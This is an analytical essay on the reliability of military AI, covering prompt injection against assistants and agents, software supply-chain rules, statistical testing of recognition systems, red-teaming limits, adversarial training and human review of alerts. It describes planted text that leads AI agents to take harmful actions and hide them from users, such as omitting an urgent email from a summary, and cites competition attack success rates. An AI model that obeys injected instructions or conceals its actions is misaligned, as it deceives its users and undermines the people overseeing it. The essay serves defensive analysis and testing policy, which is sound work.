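A language model receives its user's request and the documents it is working on as one sequence of text, and it cannot reliably tell an instruction from material it should only read. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction into a document, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. The instruction can be in white or tiny type that a person would overlook, according to Air Force Times' *Military experts warn security hole in most AI chatbots can sow chaos* (2025). Liav Caspi, a former member of the Israeli military's cyberwarfare unit, told Defense News that it was "like having a spy in your ranks". The article's examples are demonstrations on civilian products, such as Microsoft's Copilot.

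An attacker can target the assistant by writing something it will later read, such as a web page, an email or a file on a laptop that the attacker expects the army to capture. This requires no access to the model or the army's network.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, an AI agent did an ordinary civilian job, such as sorting email, repairing code or using a website, and the attacker controlled one piece of the material it read. The attacker had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, hide this from the user. In one scenario, the user asks for urgent messages, and the planted text makes the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A military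 counterpart would be an assistant that summarises reports on a target and omits the report that a school has moved in.

The participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648, or about 3 per cent, succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's general ability poorly predicted its resistance to attack.

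A rate of 0.5 per cent sounds low, but an opponent can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At a success rate of 0.5 per cent, an attacker would need about 140 attempts for an even chance of succeeding, and at 8.5 per cent only eight. In the competition, successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate. But the participants could see the conversation so far, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could watch the agent respond and then try again. An enemy planting text for a headquarters to read would know much less and might never learn whether it had worked. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable these agents are within a single exchange. The competition did not allow attacks spread over several exchanges.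 Developers have since replaced many of these models. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks, 16 per cent worked against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45 per cent against its predecessor.

Using a model that the enemy can't access gives only partial protection, because attacks that beat one model can also work on others. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on the other models. Many military assistants are built on commercial models. A former senior US official told CNN that the government's own tools are mostly just copies of commercial ones, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

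OpenAI's head of information security has called prompt injection an unsolved problem, and Caspi advises organisations to limit the damage rather than try to prevent every attack. The US Army has awarded contracts worth at least $11 million for Ask Sage, a tool that lets users restrict which data a model can access. Caspi compares an injected instruction in such a system to a spy locked in one room. An assistant without permission to send or delete files can't leak or destroy them, but it can still write a misleading summary.

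### More outside text and longer chains

An opponent who wants to influence the output of an image-recognition model has to change the scene or the training data. A language model in a headquarters reads news, web pages and captured documents, and it generally becomes more useful as it gets more of them. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* explains that this encourages armed forces to mix secret intelligence with commercial and public material. Some of that material comes from sources that an opponent can add text to.

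States and their supporters already publish text meant to influence AI models. ExecutiveGov describes research on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and accounts that has tried to get chatbots to repeat Russian propaganda. Later research found that popular chatbots cited the network's sites. A citation suggests that the chatbot read the page while answering, so it isn't evidence of poisoned training data. These were public chatbots, but the Pentagon also offers its staff commercial language models through its GenAI.mil platform.

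In the spring of 2026, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. CNN reported this on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). According to a fuller account in Hindustan Times, an analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo, and the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air for the operation. The Pentagon has issued no statement on the case. If the account is right, the second step made the error more dangerous, because a chatbot's guess reached commanders in the same format as a finding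 that an analyst had checked. No attacker was involved, but a lie planted by an enemy in the public material could have reached commanders in the same way.

The Pentagon plans to connect many more such steps. According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), Agent Network is developing AI agents for everything from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Agent Network is one of seven main projects in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a revised, unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April envisages systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it.

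Suppose four agents work in sequence: the first extracts facts from reports, the second matches them to a place, the third ranks the target and the fourth drafts the order. If each step is right 95 per cent of the time and no agent corrects an earlier error, the final draft is right about 81 per cent of the time (0.95^4). Good checks between the steps would raise that figure. A planted instruction may do more harm than this calculation implies, because agents that run on the same model are likely to be fooled by the same text. In the prompt-injection competition, one family of almost identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An agent that receives only the previous agent's final answer would also see no sign of an attack that the answer conceals.

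More agents could also help to catch errors. The new doctrine suggests that AI may quickly compare data from several platforms to confirm them. As with the Patriot batteries, agreement is weak evidence unless the sources are independent, and three agents that have all read the same false article are not independent. The proposal to check targets automatically against public maps has a similar weakness, since outsiders can submit changes to some of those maps. An old military record and a public map are still unlikely to contain the same mistake by accident, so the comparison is worth making, as long as a match doesn't replace further checks.

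### Supply-chain controls and their limits

Armed forces can make tampering harder by recording where their software comes from and controlling who may change it. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, set out such controls in *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September.

The instruction requires the Pentagon's organisations to keep a list of components (a software bill of materials) for each piece of software it covers. They must also keep a history of the software's origin and construction, with cryptographic evidence that nobody has altered it since. Before using an outside component, staff must consider how trustworthy its source is, how its developers handle security and whether a hostile state might own or control the project. The instruction tells developers to look for existing software, including open-source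 software, before writing their own. Reuse saves time and lets many teams benefit from one good inspection, but it means that one compromised component can end up in many systems.

The instruction treats AI-written code as "unverified input". Such code must go through much the same review and testing as code written by people, and a person must approve any AI-written change to functions that are critical for security or safety. Developers may use only approved AI tools, whose suppliers must guarantee that they won't train outside models on government data. The prompt-injection competition shows why review is needed. Some attackers tried to make a coding agent insert a security hole while it repaired a bug, and a reviewer who reads the change might notice the hole. Attacks on coding agents succeeded in about 2.5 per cent of attempts.

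Nobody can review a neural network in this way, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that a reader can't interpret. The cryptographic evidence would show that someone had swapped the drone camera's model on its way from the supplier to the unit, but not that the model already contained a trigger when the supplier signed it. The instruction also requires teams to set performance benchmarks for AI, meet them before deployment and monitor them afterwards. A model with a hidden trigger can meet every benchmark as long as the trigger doesn't appear in the tests, so an army also needs people who test the system as an attacker would.

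The record-keeping also has gaps. Teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". Read literally, this covers a language model that writes code for the drone, but not necessarily the pictures used to train the drone to recognise tanks. The same paragraph says that the record should make "AI-driven components" traceable, which supports a broader reading. An earlier draft provided for an "AI bill of materials" that included training data, according to Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*. A complete record of the datasets behind Defense Llama would also depend on what Meta was willing to disclose about Llama 3.

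Early research and prototypes are exempt until they move into procurement or operational use. By then, the developers may have trained the model on images whose origin nobody recorded, and that history is difficult to reconstruct.

These controls mostly fail to catch prompt injection, because the harmful text arrives in a document after officials have approved the software. The instruction requires "injection prevention", but this is an old requirement for ordinary programs, in which developers can keep commands strictly separate from data. Developers have no equally dependable way to do this inside a language model, but they can build the surrounding system so that the part that reads outside documents can't start any action, as Dziemian and colleagues recommend.

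Records of the datasets used to train each model are most useful after someone discovers an attack. If investigators find that a public collection of vehicle pictures contained a trigger, an army with these records can identify and withdraw every model it trained on that collection. Without them, it couldn't tell which models were affected and would have to treat either all of them or none as suspect.

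## Testing against an opponent who adapts

Benchmarks can miss a hidden trigger planted in a model, and they can just as easily miss that an untampered model often fails to recognize tanks under camouflage nets. Testers find either weakness only if they try inputs that expose it. The makers of a civilian product mainly need to know how often it fails under the conditions it meets in normal use, such as different customers and weather. An army also has to test for conditions that an opponent will choose after watching the system fail.

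### From intended use to repeat tests

Testing begins with a written statement of what the system is for and where it has to work. For the drone camera, this might be to find armoured vehicles by day over farmland, from below 1,500 metres, and show each one to an analyst before anyone fires. The statement should also list what the opponent is likely to do, such as hanging nets, building decoys and jamming the radio link. Without this statement, a failure rate means little because nobody can say which flights it describes. The intended use also determines how strict the test must be. If the army later connects the same camera to an autonomous weapon, no analyst will remove the false alarms, so the old pass mark will no longer be appropriate.

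Next, the testers choose what to measure, which should include at least the share of military vehicles that the camera finds, its false alarm rate, and whether its scores are calibrated. They should fix the pass mark and the number of trials before the first flight. If a camera fails 5 per cent of the time and must complete 20 trials without a failure to pass, it has a 36 per cent chance of passing by luck. A developer who submits three equally poor versions has a 74 per cent chance that at least one passes.

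The testers then draw trials at random from the operating envelope, including many roads with only civilian vehicles. The pictures must be new to the model. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026), a paper by Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, reports that a 2024 manual from the Pentagon's test office requires test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. Excluding identical pictures isn't enough, because two frames of the same truck taken a second apart are almost the same. If one is in the training data and the other is in the test, the result partly measures memorization.

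Six factors, such as season, light, height, terrain, vehicle type and camouflage, give 729 combinations if each has three settings. Fewer than twenty well-chosen flights can include every pair of settings at least once, such as each kind of camouflage on each kind of terrain. These flights will probably expose a pair of settings in which the camera always fails, but they can't measure how often it fails under any of the conditions.

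After that, the soldiers who will use the system test it with the time and information they would have in combat. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, so a trial that gave such a crew an hour would have been nearly useless. Testers can plant false detections among the real ones and count how many the crew rejects.

A separate team then tries to make the system fail. Developers shouldn't run this team, since they tend to check for failures they have already thought of, and they want the system to pass. The team needs nets, paint, decoys and jammers, and preferably a copy of the model, since an enemy may have one too.

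Testers repeat their tests whenever the software, the place of use or the opponent's behaviour changes enough to matter. Retraining the camera for snow can make it worse over sand, so the new version has to pass the old tests as well as the new ones. By contrast, a Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons instructs the services not to repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. That rule is sensible for hardware such as a gun mount, but with recognition software it is hard to know whether a change is material without testing it.

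### How much a clean record proves

A system that passes every trial may still fail later. The calculation that gave a limit of 13.3 per cent for the 21 pairs of photographs of model vehicles works for any number *n* of independent trials without a failure. Its result is called the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation 3/*n* is close enough once *n* reaches a few dozen. It takes 299 trials without a failure to support a failure rate below 1 per cent, and 2,995 to support one below 0.1 per cent. If there is a single failure, the number of trials needed to support a rate below 1 per cent rises to 473.

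In the region with 10,000 vehicles, cutting the false alarm rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent raised the military share of the alerts from 49 to 91 per cent. To support the lower rate with a test that allows no false alarms, testers would have to show the camera almost 3,000 civilian vehicles. The camera would have to be much better than the requirement to be likely to pass. If its true rate were exactly 0.1 per cent, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing, and even at 0.01 per cent it would fail about one time in four.

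It is easy to find 3,000 civilian vehicles on ordinary roads, but 3,000 test firings of a $1 million missile would cost $3 billion, so developers of expensive weapons rely heavily on simulation. A computer can run thousands of simulated attacks overnight, but they all share the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator misrepresents how snow reflects light, 10,000 successful runs over simulated snow are very weak evidence that the weapon will work over real snow.

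Real trials can share a mistake too. Suppose testers make 30 flights and the camera handles ten vehicles correctly on each, for 300 clean trials. The ten vehicles on one flight had the same weather, light and camera settings. Statisticians express how alike such results are with a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if results from the same flight are no more alike than results from different flights, and 1 if everything on a flight succeeds or fails together. With *m* trials per flight, the *n* trials are worth roughly

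*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 300 trials are worth about 55, and the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to about 5. If *ρ* is 1, they are worth 30, and the bound is 9.5 per cent.

Testers also can't estimate *ρ* from a clean record, because every result was the same, so they have to judge it from how they ran the trials. They can reduce the problem by flying more often, on different days and over different places, and counting fewer vehicles on each flight, but flights are the main expense.

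### Averages and the worst condition

Suppose a camera is right 99.5 per cent of the time in each of nine conditions and 60 per cent of the time in a tenth, when tanks are under a certain kind of net. If all ten conditions are equally common, its average accuracy is (9 × 99.5 + 60) / 10 = 95.55 per cent. An opponent who can put that net over every tank can reduce the camera's accuracy to 60 per cent.

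Now suppose a rival camera is right 94 per cent of the time in all ten conditions.

| Camera | Nine conditions | Under the net | Average | If the opponent always uses the net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99.5% | 60% | 95.55% | 60% |
| Rival | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

A buyer who compares averages will choose the first camera. But the second camera is better once the net covers more than about 14 per cent of the tanks, and an opponent who discovers the first camera's weakness has good reason to cover more than that.

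The average also depends on how often testers include each condition. If the net appears in one trial in a hundred instead of one in ten, the first camera's average rises to 99.1 per cent, although the camera hasn't changed. An honest seller could produce this higher average by testing conditions in proportion to how often the army met them last year, before the opponent had the net.

Testers should not judge every system by its worst condition alone, because an opponent may not be able to bring that condition about easily. An opponent can wait for fog but cannot create it, and a net slows down a tank crew that wants to move. The most useful report gives a result for each condition and estimates how easily an opponent could bring it about. This takes many more trials, since a claim of a failure rate below 1 per cent needs 299 clean trials for one condition and 2,990 for ten. When each condition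 has only a few trials, one will look worst through bad luck, so testers should run fresh trials in that condition before they believe the figure.

### When the attackers find nothing

A random sample supports an upper bound on the failure rate because testers draw it from the conditions they want to describe. An attack team chooses its attempts by judgement, so if it tries 299 disguises and the camera detects the target every time, testers can't conclude that fewer than 1 per cent of the enemy's disguises will work. The enemy will look for a disguise the team didn't try rather than pick at random from the team's list, and once it finds one that works, it can use it every day.

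A successful attack is much stronger evidence, since it proves that a weakness exists. The Marines who defeated DARPA's robot had first spent six days helping to train it. If the exercise had ended after those six days, the engineers could truthfully have reported that they knew of no way past the robot, but the next day the Marines got past it using a cardboard box.

An attack team can also miss vulnerabilities because it stops too soon. In the prompt-injection competition, attacks on the most resistant model succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts. At that rate, a team that makes 20 attempts has a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing. A report that "the red team found no vulnerabilities" provides almost no information unless it also gives the number of attempts and the team's hours, skills and access to the model.

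Two teams that test a system separately can provide a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain undiscovered. Suppose one finds 12 weaknesses and the other 10, and 4 appear on both lists. The second team found a third of the weaknesses the first team found. If it also found about a third of all the weaknesses, there are about 30 (12 × 10 / 4). The teams have found 18 between them, which leaves about 12. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many appear in a second catch. For software the estimate is probably too low, because both teams will find the easy weaknesses and may both miss the hard ones. It would still be more informative than a single team's report that it found no weaknesses.

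### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on these tests is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It requires realistic tests to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapons will work as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

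The Department of Defense's 2012 version said that these measures "will ensure" such performance, and it mentioned adaptive adversaries but not their countermeasures. Scharre (2023) calls the change from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence" a softer requirement. He is right about that sentence, though the new directive's section on testing still says that the tests are "to ensure" that weapons work against adaptive adversaries. The softer phrase is more accurate, because no number of clean trials can rule out failure, but the directive doesn't say how much confidence is sufficient. It leaves minimum thresholds of risk and reliability to the Pentagon's head of research and engineering.

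People can also disagree about what counts as "realistic and practicable." The phrase means testers don't have to prepare for absurd tricks, but before the Marines' exercise, few people would have considered somersaults a realistic countermeasure.

Other passages do account for the opponent. The Department of Defense's definition of failure includes the effects of jamming, spoofing and decoys, so a missile that hits a wooden decoy launcher has failed even if its software worked as written. Testers must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram an AI system with new data. The military must monitor the weapon in use and retest it if changes to its design or surroundings require it.

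Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. For the second approval, the officials must verify that the tests assessed performance under realistic conditions, "including possible adversary actions". A modified weapon needs a new review if the expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials previously considered. The directive exempts several groups of weapons from this senior review, but not from the tests. These include supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

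The directive does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapons, so a decision-support system such as the Maven Smart System appears to fall outside it, even though its errors can lead to the same strike as an autonomous weapon's errors. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would bring such software under the rules.

The directive's current status is unclear. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. No report of a new version had appeared by early December, although the Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it. Yearly reviews could help the rules keep up with opponents as well as with technology. But Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about the risks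 of a rapid update, and asked what would reduce those risks if the new version compressed testing. The House version of the 2026 defense bill would also order an update, and the Senate version is more specific about what the update should contain, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### Who sets the standards and does the tests

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to get an independent view of whether weapons work in the hands of troops. Under Directive 3000.09, the office oversees the development of standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, and approves the test plans of the largest programmes and of others it chooses to oversee. Its manual on AI calls for a "data card" describing each dataset.

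Testers increasingly present their results as an assurance case, a structured argument from test evidence that a system is trustworthy enough for a particular range of uses. Courtney reports that the Army, Navy and Air Force each decide what counts as enough evidence. They have no joint standard for sample sizes, statistical methods or the attacks that a system must withstand. If the Air Force certifies software that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers have no obligation even to read the Air Force's case.

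Some of this variety is justified, since sonar and aerial tracking need different tests. But when one service requires 300 trials without a failure and another requires 3,000 for a similar risk, their similar-looking certificates represent different levels of evidence. The defence act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to develop a common framework, including performance standards and testing procedures.

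Britain's equivalent policy is JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies to AI across defence, including decision-support software as well as weapons. It covers a system's whole life, from planning and requirements to operation, and calls for verification and validation along the way. Each defence organisation must have a senior officer accountable for its responsible use of AI. Like the American directive, it sets no common error rate, so the result depends on the standard each project sets and who checks it.

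The Pentagon has fewer people to check tests than it had in early 2025. That May, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff of 94, arguing that some of its work was redundant. The services run most of the tests themselves, so the number of trials didn't fall by half, but the cut left fewer people outside the services who can question a test plan or notice that 300 trials came from 30 flights.

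The office that teaches the Pentagon's staff about responsible AI is even smaller. It is allowed ten staff but had filled only three posts by February 2026, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), which describes the GAO's audit. The auditors also questioned officials from ten of more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. Still, without that monitoring, nobody will know when the opponent's behaviour has made the old test results irrelevant.

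The schedule is also getting shorter. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of their release. Courtney writes that security approval alone often takes three to six months for software on military networks. To support a claim that a model fails less than 0.1 per cent of the time, testers would need to run about 100 independent trials a day for those 30 days without a failure, then start again with the next model. A month may well be enough for a model that summarises meeting notes. According to the strategy, moving too slowly is the greater risk, and it creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Many of the testing rules are Pentagon policy, so the board could in principle waive them.

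### Predicting errors or learning from use

More testing alone would not let a commander predict what a system will do in the next war. In *Artificial Intelligence and War*, a June 2025 CSIS report, Kuntz argues that the Pentagon lacks the tools to predict the accuracy and robustness of its algorithms and doesn't appear to be developing such tools.

Her argument starts from military need. Chinese missiles can now threaten the ships, ports and camps that the United States would use to send forces to defend an ally. One answer is a network that detects hundreds or thousands of attacking vehicles or ships, assigns a weapon to each and fires. Taiwan is only about 100 miles from the Chinese mainland, so people might not have time to approve each shot. Someone in a command centre or the White House would have to decide beforehand whether to let the network fire on its own, and to decide that, they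 would need to forecast what it would hit.

Kuntz finds that individual programmes sometimes have excellent measures of their own, but they lack common measures that would work in the field, in a command centre and in a wargame. She thinks general principles such as "reliable" and "traceable" don't fill that gap because a leader can't calculate anything from them.

Part of such a tool could be a simple weighted average. A planner would multiply the test result for each condition by the share of the battle that condition is likely to make up, then add the products. If half the tanks will be under the troublesome net, the first camera should be right about 80 per cent of the time (0.5 × 99.5 + 0.5 × 60). The software could also warn the planner that nobody has tested the camera in smoke. Estimating the shares is harder, because the figure of one half is a guess about the opponent and may be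 wrong by the second day.

Kuntz relies on public information, so she can't rule out secret work. Congress has also ordered the common assessment framework since she wrote. But that order suggests Congress saw a gap too, and a framework for assessing models is not yet a way to forecast how they will perform against a particular enemy.

Some argue instead that armies learn faster by using the systems. Hegseth has set up Project Agincourt to create an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would unite the military's scattered drone efforts. In a letter of 19 October 2026, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity and which it cuts, MeriTalk reports. They promised that nobody would declare the new systems ready on paper.

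A real opponent tries things that no test plan lists, and a unit that loses drones to a new jammer has good reason to want a fix within days. Forecasts from a test range can be out of date before anyone uses them.

However, errors are hard to measure in combat. Nobody identifies every vehicle on a battlefield, so missed targets go uncounted, and a strike on a decoy may be recorded as a success. Judged by Russia's own count of destroyed HIMARS launchers, its targeting would have looked excellent. Rare errors are also hard to measure from a small number of engagements. The eleven Patriot engagements in Iraq were far too few to establish a low failure rate. When the error is an attack on civilians, any lesson comes too late to protect the people attacked.

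Exercises avoid the deaths of combat, and instruments can record where every vehicle really was. But an exercise is only as good as the team that plays the enemy, which has to be free to cheat in the ways a real enemy would.

The two sides agree on more than it first appears. Kuntz accepts that armies learn quickly in war, but objects that they often learn from what the adversary does to them. She too wants to give field commanders money and authority. They would test new systems in well-instrumented wargames and compete with the Pentagon's AI office to build the best forecasting tools. The two sides disagree about how much an army must be able to predict before it relies on a system. For a cheap drone that attacks only what its operator has picked out, a short exercise and quick corrections may be enough. The case for prediction first is much stronger for a network that could fire on thousands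 of targets without further approval, because it might fail everywhere at once.

Kuntz would allow two to four years for these experiments. Under Project Agincourt, the new command is meant to be in initial operation by 1 October 2027, a year after Hegseth announced it, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Vincent lists near-term deadlines for a commander, career fields and new legal authorities, but none for tests.

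## Limits on use and the human check

An army can still use a system with known weaknesses if it avoids the conditions in which the system fails. If the drone camera finds tanks well over farmland by day but poorly over snow, the army can fly it over farmland by day. This gets harder when the army puts the same recognition model into a weapon that strikes without further approval, because someone has to set the limits before launch. Directive 3000.09 requires American autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or get an operator's input.

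Every limit lets some real targets escape, and an opponent who works out the limit can use it to avoid attack. Armies publish very little about how many targets they miss because of their limits, so the figures in the next examples are invented.

### Area, time, target type and number of attacks

Limits on area and time reduce the number of civilian vehicles that the weapon meets. The number it can be expected to mistake for tanks is roughly

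*f* × *r* × *A* × *t*

where *f* is the false alarm rate, *r* is the number of new civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour, *A* is the area in square kilometres and *t* is the time in hours. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent and two new vehicles per square kilometre per hour, a weapon that searches 10 square kilometres for an hour meets 20 civilian vehicles. It will make about one mistake in every five flights. If it searches 100 square kilometres for five hours, it meets 1,000 and makes about ten mistakes in a single flight. A short flight also helps because the user's knowledge goes out of date. A road that was empty at nine may be full of refugees by two. Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, recommends tight limits on area and time for defensive systems that commanders authorise in advance.

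Limits on where and how long the weapon can search prevent it from attacking tanks that are outside the area or arrive too late. An opponent who notices that nothing is ever hit west of the river will park tanks there, and one who knows that the weapon can search for only an hour will keep them under trees for that long. False navigation signals can also lead the weapon out of its permitted area without its software detecting the error. The user can allow for this by leaving a margin inside the boundary, but the margin can greatly reduce the area left to search. If the permitted area is a square with sides of 10 kilometres and the position could be wrong by 3 kilometres, only a square with sides of 4 kilometres is safe to search, which is 16 per cent of the original area.

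Restricting the weapon to certain types of target helps when the model confuses military and civilian vehicles. Army trucks and farm trucks look alike from the air, but few civilian vehicles resemble a tank. The restriction relies on the model's label, however, so it does not protect a bus that the model has labelled a tank. It also stops the weapon from attacking the trucks that carry the tanks' fuel and ammunition. An opponent can respond by moving its soldiers and guns into ordinary pickups, which protects them from this weapon and makes the other side's soldiers more suspicious of every pickup in the area.

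A cap on the number of attacks is the best protection against an error that repeats. Suppose the model mistakes one type of bus for a tank, and a convoy of 40 such buses leaves a besieged town. Without a cap, a swarm of drones might attack all 40. If the swarm has to stop after two attacks until a person has looked at the results, 38 buses are still intact when someone discovers the mistake. The drones have to share the cap, which requires a radio link, because a hundred drones with a limit of one attack each can still make a hundred attacks. If the convoy really is 40 tanks, the cap delays attacks on the other 38. A cap also makes decoys more valuable, because two wooden launchers are enough to use it up.

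### Confidence, a second sensor and a safe state

A minimum confidence score stops the weapon from acting on doubtful detections. It gives little protection against a model that assigns high scores to wrong detections, like the one in the US Air Force test. A high minimum also makes hiding easier. A net or printed patch that lowers a tank's score to 0.6 protects the tank if the minimum is 0.8, but not if it is 0.5.

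Requiring confirmation from a second kind of sensor can reduce false alarms much more than it reduces detections. In the example of the drone over 10,000 vehicles, the camera reported 95 of 100 military vehicles and 99 civilian ones. Suppose a thermal sensor confirms 90 per cent of the military vehicles that the camera reports and 5 per cent of the civilian ones. About five civilian vehicles and 85 or 86 military ones then remain on the list. This works only to the extent that the two sensors make different mistakes. If the camera's false alarms are mostly large vehicles with hot engines, the thermal sensor will confirm many of them.

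When both sensors have to agree, a decoy must fool both, but a real tank can escape detection by fooling only one, for example with a cover that hides its heat. An army that mainly fears hitting the wrong thing should accept the greater risk of missing a real tank, but a crew facing a tank attack may not want to.

The last limit is a safe state, which the system enters when it loses its signals or receives data unlike anything in its tests. Khachatryan proposes that systems limit themselves to surveillance when their data may be outdated or corrupted. A drone can do this by circling without firing, or it can fly home. An air defence battery may have no safe state, because holding fire can leave people undefended against an incoming missile.

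A safe state also gives the opponent a way to stop an attack. If a drone stops attacking when it loses its radio link, a jammer protects every tank within its range. That is why the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation considers jammed environments the strongest military argument for autonomy. It adds that an unintended attack is also most dangerous in these environments, because nobody can call the weapon back. Smoke or unusual paint can trigger a safe state too, if the software treats them as abnormal.

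These limits work best where there is little the model could mistake for a target. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his time as a US Army Ranger platoon leader to argue that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but not in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. The contrast is reasonable, but he makes the sky sound simpler than it is. The Patriot missile system's fatal errors in 2003 all happened in airspace that its own side controlled.

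### Training on attacks and screening inputs

Developers can also try to make the model itself harder to fool. In adversarial training, an algorithm takes each training picture, searches for the small change that most increases the model's error, and then trains the model to give the right answer for the changed picture. In symbols, it looks for the model settings *θ* that minimise

the average of max *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*)

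where *x* is a picture, *y* its correct label, *L* the model's error and *δ* the change. The maximum is over all changes up to a fixed size.

Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT published the best-known test of this method in 2017. They used tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, such as ships, trucks and cats, and let the attacker alter each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

| Training | Normal pictures correct | Attacked pictures correct |
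|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training does protect the model, but it lowers accuracy on normal pictures by about eight percentage points. On these figures, it raises overall accuracy only if the opponent attacks more than about 16 per cent of the pictures. Later models do better. After seven years of work, the best one that researchers had reported by 2024 was right on about 94 per cent of normal pictures and 74 per cent of attacked ones, but on a task far easier than finding a tank under a camouflage net.

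The training also protects mainly against the kind of change the developers chose to train against. A model that withstands tiny changes to every pixel may still fail to detect a vehicle with a large printed square on its roof, or a Marine hiding in a cardboard box.

Input screening uses a separate check to examine data before it reaches the model. The Dutch network that redraws pieces of an image and looks for large errors could screen images, and a filter can look for planted instructions in text before a language model processes it. An attacker who knows about the screen can adapt by searching for a pattern that fools the model and passes the screen. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get around all thirteen of the recently published image-classifier defences they examined, although the inventors of most had tried to test them against adaptive attackers.

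Defences for language models have performed no better. In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested twelve of them, some based on training and others on filters. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers tailored their attacks to each defence, more than 90 per cent of the attacks succeeded against most of the defences.

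Those attackers could try many times and see how the system responded, which an enemy often can't do. Screening is still useful against an opponent who copies an old attack, and an alarm alerts the user to an attempted attack. Screening makes more sense as a trigger for the safe state or a human check than as a reason to trust whatever passes it.

### The reviewer's error rate

A person who checks alerts has an error rate, which an army can measure as it would for any other component. In the example of the drone over 10,000 vehicles, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the 99 false alerts passes about 20, and one who catches 20 per cent under time pressure passes about 79.

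The test has to measure both the catch rate and how many of the 95 correct alerts the reviewer keeps, because a reviewer who rejects every alert catches all the false ones.

| Reviewer | False alerts caught | Correct alerts kept | Civilian vehicles left | Military vehicles left | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 80% | 95% | 20 | 90 | 18% |
| Hurried | 20% | 95% | 79 | 90 | 47% |
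| Distrustful | 80% | 55% | 20 | 52 | 27% |
| Rejects half at random | 50% | 50% | about 50 | about 48 | 51% |

The reviewer in the last row rejects 97 alerts, but the list is as bad afterwards as it was before. A headquarters that recorded only the number of rejections might think this reviewer the second most careful of the four, after the distrustful one.

Limited time restricts how thoroughly reviewers can check alerts. If checking one alert against a second source takes ten minutes, 194 alerts take about 32 hours. One analyst on an eight-hour shift has about two and a half minutes for each. Press reports gave a time of 20 seconds for Lavender, though some researchers now doubt that figure. At that rate, the analyst could finish the whole list in just over an hour, but would have time only to look at each picture, not to find out anything new about it.

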